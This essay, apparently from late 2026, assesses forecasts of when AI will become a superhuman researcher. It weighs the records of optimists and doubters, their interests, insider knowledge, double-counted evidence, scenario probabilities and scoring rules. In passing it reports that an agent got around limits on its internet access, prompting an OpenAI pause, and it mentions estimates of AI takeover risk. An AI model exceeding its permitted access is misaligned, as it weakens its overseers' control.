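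Redwood also worked out the interim milestones that Anthropic's forecast implied. By September 2026, AI would usually finish engineering tasks that take a person many months. In October, OpenAI's agents were finishing 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help. That is another company's data, but the gap is so large that Anthropic will very probably miss its date. Amodei's definition of powerful AI included writing extremely good novels and proving unsolved theorems, and AI has already done the second.

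Redwood's own reasoning was too cautious in another respect. Redwood relied mainly on METR's trend and expected time horizons to reach 16 hours at 50% success and three hours at 80% by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview had reached both by May.

Amodei's later statements are looser. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power", which gives no date to check. Five months later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called powerful AI likely if the scaling laws, which relate computing power to capability, held for "a year or two longer". This conditional forecast puts powerful AI between mid-2027 and mid-2028, later than his original window.

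### The doubters' record

In March 2022 Gary Marcus published an essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". GPT-4 came out a year later, and progress has been fast since. His complaint that deep learning systems are unreliable has held up much better than his title. In November 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao expected that AI would not solve the hardest problems in the FrontierMath benchmark for at least several years. Epoch added an even harder tier in 2025, and AI had saturated it by September 2026.

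*Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* dismissed short timelines based on straight lines on graphs. Its author later added "EDIT 2026: It looks like I was wrong!" at the top, a more visible correction than most forecasters on either side make.

Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who later ran AI at Tesla, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away and that this would be the decade of agents, not the year of agents. He said of the agents, "They just don't work." According to Fortune (2025), he described his timeline as "five to ten times pessimistic" compared with many public predictions.

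Two months later he was relying on them. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he went from writing about 80% of his code by hand in November to leaving about 80% to agents in December. In a post reproduced in Ramblings of Software Craftsman's *Karpathy* (2026), he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Willison (2026) quotes him as saying in early 2026 that coding agents basically only started working in December.

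Karpathy failed to foresee how soon coding agents would become useful. His longer forecast, that AGI is a decade away, was about an agent that you could hire like an employee or an intern, as Willison (2025) noted in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Even after changing his mind about coding, Karpathy warned that the models made "subtle conceptual errors" and failed to ask for clarification. His decade has nine years left. His reversal on coding is a reason to trust the longer forecast less, but it doesn't refute it.

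Other people changed their minds almost as quickly. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) says he recorded a video about why many experts' timelines had lengthened, but opinion had swung back by the time he published it.

Optimists and doubters have both made bad predictions, so a reader can't settle the question by trusting the side with the better record. These cases aren't a random sample, because people remember the most embarrassing ones. Most of the claims also lack a numerical probability, which makes it impossible to tell an unlucky forecaster from an overconfident one.

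### Claims that are still open

| Claim | How firmly stated | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: powerful AI | "We expect" | July 2027 |
| Altman: robots that do real-world tasks | "May" | End of 2027 |
| OpenAI: an automated AI researcher | A target | March 2028 |
| Amodei: powerful AI if scaling laws hold | "Likely" | Mid-2028 |
| Jack Clark: an AI that builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, roughly 60% by the end of 2028 | End of 2028 |

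Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made his forecast in May 2026, and it is the easiest to score because it includes probabilities. He gives the event a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2028. Suppose a sceptic gives it 10%. If it happens, Clark will have given that outcome six times the probability the sceptic did. If it doesn't, the sceptic will have given that outcome 2.25 times the probability Clark did (90% against 40%). A success should therefore improve Clark's standing more than a failure should harm it.

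OpenAI's date is a goal, and a company can sensibly aim for a date it has only a one-in-three chance of meeting, so missing it won't show that OpenAI's staff were overconfident. Zvi wrote in November, in *AI #195*, that superhuman AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, and "also might not". That forecast is honest, but no outcome could count against it.

### Who benefits from an early or a late date

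AI companies raise enormous sums on the expectation that their products will become far more capable. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, two weeks after METR's report on its progress. Eight days before the listing, Willison (2026) quoted a text in which the company described its methods for getting more from its chips as a competitive advantage that could grow faster "as we approach recursive self-improvement". TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that OpenAI is expected to go public in 2027. Start-ups working on self-improvement have also raised several huge early funding rounds, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

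An early date also helps with hiring, because ambitious researchers want to be where they think the breakthrough will happen. A date can also support a political argument. Amodei uses the speed of AI to argue that Congress is too slow, while people who oppose new laws have a reason to prefer late dates. Safety organisations attract more donations and attention if the danger seems close, and the AI Futures Project became famous for its scenario "AI 2027".

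Doubters have interests too. Some have built an audience on scepticism and would be embarrassed to give it up, and researchers with a rival approach gain if language models disappoint. Hope can also bias doubters. The blogger akiranin, in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?*, admits that a long-held doubt about RSI was at least as much a sincere hope as a technical belief.

None of these interests makes a claim false. Suppose a company has a 90% chance of announcing rapid progress if the progress is real, and a 70% chance if it isn't. Someone who thought rapid progress was 50% likely should move to only 56% after the announcement. If an independent evaluator has a 60% chance of reporting rapid progress if it is real, and a 10% chance if it isn't, the same person should move from 50% to 86% after that report. These numbers are invented, but they show why an interested party's statement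 deserves less weight without being evidence against the claim. A reader who wants stronger evidence can ask for the data.

Interests can also conflict. METR's finding could impress Anthropic's investors, but ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) presented it as a contradiction of Amodei's calls to slow down. People sometimes speak against their interests, too. Redwood works on AI safety and thinks there is about a 20% chance of an AI takeover within ten years, yet it argued publicly that Anthropic's date was far too early. Exame's *A IA pode ficar mais inteligente que os humanos* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that companies were racing towards a self-improving superintelligence. He later pledged to donate his shares in the company. The pledge is good evidence that he is sincere,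 though sincere people can be wrong about dates.

Karpathy's interests changed when he joined Anthropic in May 2026, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI founding member and inventor of ‘vibe coding,’ defects*. He had changed his mind about coding agents five months earlier, so the new job is a poor explanation for that change. If he now gave an earlier date for AGI, readers would have more reason to ask whether his job had influenced it.

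### What insiders know

Company staff use models that the public hasn't seen, which gives them one advantage. METR's estimate for Anthropic depended partly on such models. Staff may know something important when they describe what an unreleased model does today.

Insiders have a much smaller advantage in predicting events a year or more away. They may see the next few months of progress in an unreleased model, but they still have to guess whether the trend will continue and which obstacles lie ahead. They may also agree with one another because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to take jobs at companies trying to build it, rather than because they have seen the same evidence.

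Insiders can be wrong even about their own company. According to Redwood, an Anthropic employee told a conference in 2025 that AI wrote 90% of the company's code, a claim Redwood considers plainly false. Insiders can also understate progress. METR thought Anthropic's August 2026 risk report understated how much the company's research had sped up.

An outsider should therefore give more weight to an insider's claim if it describes something the insider can observe now, in enough detail that others could later prove it wrong. Redwood trusts precise statements in Anthropic's system cards more than remarks in interviews, because more people check the statements in the cards. A report by outsiders with access to the company, such as METR's, deserves still more weight, even though Anthropic's redactions stop readers from checking METR's reasoning. Readers can also compare what staff say about an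 unreleased model with its performance after release. If the descriptions prove accurate several times in a row, the next one deserves more trust.

In May, Clark, a well-informed co-founder of the company with the fastest measured progress, gave about a 30% chance that an AI able to build its successor alone would arrive by 2027. That milestone is similar to a superhuman AI researcher, so an outsider who adopted his view would not expect one by 2027. He may have raised his estimate since METR's report.

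## Turn the evidence into a probability

Clark's 30% is one person's judgement, and a reader who has followed the evidence can work out their own figure. One practical method is to describe a few ways the world might be, decide how likely each is, and estimate the chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) by the end of 2027 in each. The reader first has to work out how much of the evidence is independent, because much of it comes from the same few sources.

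### Count shared evidence once

The six reasons one could easily list by late November 2026 to expect a SAR soon are far from independent. They are METR's time horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Anthropic's version of that index (AECI), METR's report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project's new dates and Christiano's warnings. The two indexes and the horizon chart cover many of the same models and favour tasks that a computer can check. If developers get better at training for such tasks, all three rise, whether or not AI has become better at open-ended research. Naam points out that other famous charts of a coming takeoff also often rely on METR's time-horizon concept and data.

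The forecasters also share evidence and personal ties. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the single biggest source of their November revision. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says the report also changed the minds of other experts who had thought recursive self-improvement was further off. Mother Jones describes a small community in which Cotra, who works at METR, is married to Christiano. They may all be right, but if METR's estimate is wrong, many of their forecasts will be wrong too.

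The cost of double counting is easy to calculate with odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

A reader who gives rapid, AI-driven acceleration a 20% chance starts with odds of 1 to 4. If the reader thinks METR's findings are three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the odds become 3 to 4, or 43%. If the reader then counts three experts' reactions to the report as three more findings of the same strength, the probability rises to 95%. The reactions do add some evidence, because the experts know the field and have seen other evidence. If each reaction multiplies the odds by 1.2 instead of 3, the probability is 56%.

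To avoid this mistake, a reader can group the evidence by where it came from and judge each group as a whole.

| Source | What belongs together | What it suggests about 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarks | Time horizons, the ECI, mathematics results | A SAR is more likely |
| Anthropic's internal data | METR's report, staff surveys, the automation index, forecasts revised because of them | A SAR is more likely, but much of the data is hidden |
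| Agents doing real research | OpenAI's and Google's success rates, the two rejected papers | A SAR is less likely |
| Economics of research | Estimates of returns and bottlenecks | Unclear |
| Wider opinion | Surveys, expert panels, Metaculus | A SAR is less likely |

Even these groups overlap, since the main measurement in METR's report is itself a benchmark index.

### Three pictures of the world

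All the numbers in this table are invented, and they assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development down.

| Picture | What is true in it | Weight | Chance of a SAR by the end of 2027 | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | AI causes most of Anthropic's speed-up, the pace keeps rising, and AI soon chooses experiments well | 40% | 70% | 28% |
| Middling | AI's help is real, but the pace settles at about twice the old one and research judgement improves gradually | 35% | 25% | 8.75% |
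| Slow | Much of the speed-up was a one-off or exists mainly on benchmarks, and messy work stays hard | 25% | 3% | 0.75% |
| **Total** | | **100%** | | **37.5%** |

The result is about 38%. Nearly three-quarters of it comes from the fast picture, so the weight on that picture matters most.

| Fast | Middling | Slow | Chance of a SAR by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25% | 15% | 49% |
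| 40% | 35% | 25% | 38% |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 25% |
| 10% | 30% | 60% | 16% |

A reader who trusts METR's judgement about the hidden evidence might choose the first row, while one who finds OpenAI's data on real research tasks more convincing might choose the third. Either choice makes a SAR in 2027 a serious possibility, but doesn't justify saying that it will happen.

The total also depends on the chance you assign within each picture. Cutting the fast picture's 70% to 50% lowers the total from 38% to 30%. Even if AI is driving rapid acceleration, one failed training run could delay a SAR until spring 2028.

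### What 90% confidence requires

If the fast picture gives only a 70% chance, no set of weights can produce 90%. A confident forecaster therefore needs a more extreme fast picture. Let it give a SAR in 2027 a 95% chance, and let everything else give 25%. If w is the weight on the fast picture:

0.95w + 0.25(1 − w) = 0.9, so w ≈ 0.93

The forecaster has to be about 93% sure of the fast picture. That leaves 7% for the combined chance that METR overestimated AI's share of the acceleration, that research judgement improves slowly, that experiments run short of chips, or that something nobody has thought of gets in the way. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so 93% is hard to justify even for someone who has seen that evidence.

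"Not before 2040" fails the same test. If the chance of no SAR before 2040 is 95% under the slow picture and 15% under the others, a forecaster needs to put about 94% of the weight on the slow picture to be 90% confident. That means being almost certain that the recent acceleration will fade and that nobody will find a way around the remaining obstacles in 13 years. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, even under a very strict definition. Someone who doubts it will happen in 2027 needs much more evidence to conclude that it won't happen before 2040.

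### Chains of milestones

Some forecasts give a date for the last milestone in a sequence: a SAR, then AI that matches top experts at virtually everything (TED-AI), then superintelligence (ASI). If each milestone has to come before the next, all of them must be reached by that date. The chance of reaching a milestone by then can't be higher than the chance of reaching the one before it, and a delay at any step leaves less time for the rest.

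But multiplying the chances is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose that if a SAR arrives by the end of 2027, the chance that TED-AI also arrives by then is 60% in the fast picture, 25% in the middling one and 10% in the slow one. With the original weights, the average is 35%. Multiplying that by the 38% chance of a SAR gives 13%.

That figure is too low, because the arrival of a SAR in 2027 would be strong evidence for the fast picture and would raise that picture's weight from 40% to 75%. The average chance of TED-AI then rises to 51%, and the chance of both milestones by the deadline is 19%. If ASI follows by the same deadline in 30% of those cases, its overall chance is about 6%. So a reader can think a SAR in 2027 is quite likely and still think superintelligence that year is very unlikely.

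The same calculation can be run backwards to check someone else's forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of a SAR in 2027 and a 50% chance of TED-AI that year, and expects TED-AI only after a SAR. This implies that if a SAR arrives in 2027, there is an 83% chance (50 ÷ 60) that TED-AI follows before the end of the year. If the SAR came in September, that would leave four months for TED-AI to follow.

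### What a deliberate slowdown would change

The 38% forecast is conditional on there being no substantial slowdown. To make it unconditional, a reader needs the chance of a slowdown, which probably depends on how fast AI is improving, since rapid progress frightens people. The next table is based on the same invented pictures and the assumption that a substantial slowdown would rule out a SAR in 2027.

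| Picture | Weight | SAR in 2027 without a slowdown | Chance of a slowdown | Contribution to the overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 40% | 70% | 40% | 16.8% |
| Middling | 35% | 25% | 20% | 7% |
| Slow | 25% | 3% | 5% | 0.7% |
| **Total** | | **38%** | | **about 25%** |

A government deciding whether to impose a slowdown needs the 38%, because it wants to know what would happen without one. A business that can't influence the decision and is planning for 2028 needs the 25%.

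Slowdowns can happen, but they can also be small, as they were in 2026. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access. Yet METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the old rate in October, and by early December, according to Zvi, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the latest frontier model. The pauses may have delayed some work by weeks, but they clearly didn't stop rapid progress.

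A longer slowdown would need companies or governments to agree. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a voluntary global slowdown, while Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. In a second essay on pacing, Amodei set out what he wanted from AI legislation and described steps Anthropic had already taken alone. OpenAI proposed tracking how well its newly pretrained models predict text, to measure progress and help pace it. These steps make a coordinated slowdown more plausible, but stated support is weak evidence of what a company will do when slowing down means giving up something valuable.

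The forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes no "substantial deliberate slowdown". Anyone who wants to score it should decide now what counts as substantial, for example a pause of at least three months in training at the two leading companies. Otherwise, people could use any brief pause to excuse the forecast if it fails for other reasons.

A conditional forecast can also hide most of the disagreement in its condition. One method in the November update, a simple model by Tom Davidson, predicts superintelligence in around a year if there is a "software-only singularity", in which better software alone keeps accelerating progress. Much of the disagreement is about whether that will happen. Someone who gives it a 40% chance can't use the model's date for the other 60%.

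### What swings in a forecast can show

A probability should already include what the forecaster expects to learn. If someone gives a SAR in 2027 a 38% chance but expects the next METR report to raise that to 50% on average, they should say 50% now. Zvi makes a similar complaint about the late updates in November, saying people should have asked themselves beforehand what a report from inside Anthropic was likely to show. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

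A forecaster can follow this rule and still predict the *direction* of a change, though people often assume otherwise. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains that someone who is 99% sure a candidate has won an election, and is about to read the result, should expect to become more confident. Their confidence has a 99% chance of rising by one percentage point and a 1% chance of falling by 99, so the average change is zero.

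The rule applies to probabilities, not to median dates. If an event that hasn't happened yet has a 10% chance of happening each year, its median date is always about six and a half years away. Each year that passes without the event therefore moves the median date a year later, even though the forecaster has learned nothing surprising.

Carlsmith also says that a forecaster should never see more than a 1-in-x chance that their probability will later become x times as high. In August, Kokotajlo put the chance of TED-AI arriving before 2028 at 23%. If he is now at 50%, the middle of his group's range, his probability is 2.2 times as high. By Carlsmith's rule, he should have seen at most a 46% chance in August of ever reaching 50%, so the increase alone is unremarkable.

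Repeated reversals are more revealing. For a coherent forecaster who starts at probability p, the squared changes should on average add up to a fixed amount by the time the outcome is known:

average total of squared changes = p × (1 − p)

A hypothetical forecaster gives a SAR in 2027 a 40% chance, drops to 10% after revising a model, moves to 15%, and then jumps to 55% after a surprising report. The squared changes total 0.25, slightly more than the 0.24 that the forecaster should have expected for the whole period. The final move will bring the total to about 0.56 if it is to 0%, or about 0.46 if it is to 100%. Either total is roughly twice the expected amount, which suggests that some of the probabilities, most likely the 10%, were too confident.

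The AI Futures Project's record looks a little like this. In 2025 its dates moved later, then in April 2026 they moved earlier, and in November much earlier. In their defence, the forecasters had said they would update in both directions, and some of their published ranges were very wide. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by Toby Ord, describes a forecast Kokotajlo made earlier in 2026, with a median of 2030 and a middle 80% from 2027 to after 2050.

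Swings in a person's forecasts can't show which forecast is right. Someone who says 1% every year and ignores all the evidence will look steady. A good forecaster can also meet several real surprises in a row, so one person's record is weak evidence of overconfidence. Some changes come from finding a mistake in a model, and refusing to correct it for the sake of consistency would make the forecast worse. When people find that their old number was badly wrong, Carlsmith advises them to say "oops" and change it.

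### How scoring punishes false confidence

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a penalty. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where "yes" is 1 and "no" is 0, so a lower score is better. The last column assumes that the true chance of a SAR in 2027 is 38%.

| Forecast | Penalty if a SAR arrives | Penalty if it doesn't | Average penalty |
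|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| 38% | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| 99% | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

If the true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the average penalty is:

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Nobody can avoid the first part, which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The second part is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and it is zero only when p equals q. Saying 60% adds little to the average penalty here because it is fairly close to 38%, while saying 90% more than doubles it. A sceptic who says 5% is also penalised for too much confidence.

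A logarithmic rule penalizes extreme forecasts more heavily when they are wrong. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A wrong forecast of 99% gets twice the penalty of a wrong forecast of 90%, and a wrong forecast of 100% gets an infinite penalty.

A single outcome doesn't show who forecasts well. If a SAR arrives in 2027, the person who said 99% will get the best score even if 38% was the better judgement. Readers need many scored forecasts, such as quarterly ones about time horizons, revenue and research speed, to tell skill from luck.

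### Acting without a confident date

People who warn about 2027 can reply that nobody needs certainty before acting. In Ord's example, a mayor can't ignore a 20% chance that the volcano beside the town will erupt next year.

This is right, and it means that many precautions can be justified without exaggeration. Suppose that better security at AI companies would cost $1 billion and prevent $20 billion of damage if a SAR arrived in 2027. It would be worth buying at any probability above 5%, so the difference between 38% and 90% wouldn't matter. If a much broader measure cost $10 billion and prevented the same damage, it would be worth buying only above 50%, so a false 90% would lead to the wrong decision. A missed date also does harm. Ord expects that some people will treat concerns about AI as discredited when 2027 ends without the events of *AI 2027*.

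Another reply is that decisive evidence may reach the public too late. Companies keep their best models and data to themselves, and Mother Jones notes that if those who expect huge risks soon are right, there isn't much time to wait for better evidence. This is a good reason not to read too much into the lack of public proof. Suppose there was a 20% chance of seeing decisive public evidence by now if the fast picture is true, and a 2% chance if it isn't. Not seeing any should then lower the fast picture's weight only from 40% to 35%. Secrecy can explain why the drop is small, but it can't justify raising the weight. Readers also have to allow that they might have interpreted the hidden data differently.

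Governments and companies can partly solve the timing problem by deciding in advance what they will do when a measurement reaches a certain level. Rodriguez explains that Anthropic, for example, plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its AI development by the time AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR's estimate is already at about that level, so a trigger is useful only if someone promptly measures whether it has been reached and the company can't dispute the result afterwards.

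The most persuasive reply is that demanding strong evidence favours long timelines by default. If people treat every unproved early date as false, they end up accepting late dates that nobody has had to defend. "Not before 2040" should require as much evidence as "in 2027", and neither has enough for 90% confidence. Some of the imbalance is legitimate, however, because "not in 2027" covers every later year as well as never. It can easily be more likely than not even if no particular late date is likely.

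A wide range of dates remains, and a plan has to work across it. Zvi rejects both plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that fail if the crucial events come later. Ord divides Kokotajlo's earlier forecast for TED-AI by US presidential term: 28% in the current one, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. Planning only for the most likely term would ignore almost two-thirds of the forecast. Ord's own median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, though Wiblin reports that Ord can't rule it out within nine months. Ord gives it about a one-in-five chance in the next five years, so a book or a new research field that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80% of its expected value. Someone who puts that chance at 60% should count only 40% of the project's full value, and should still start it if the next-best option is worth less than that.
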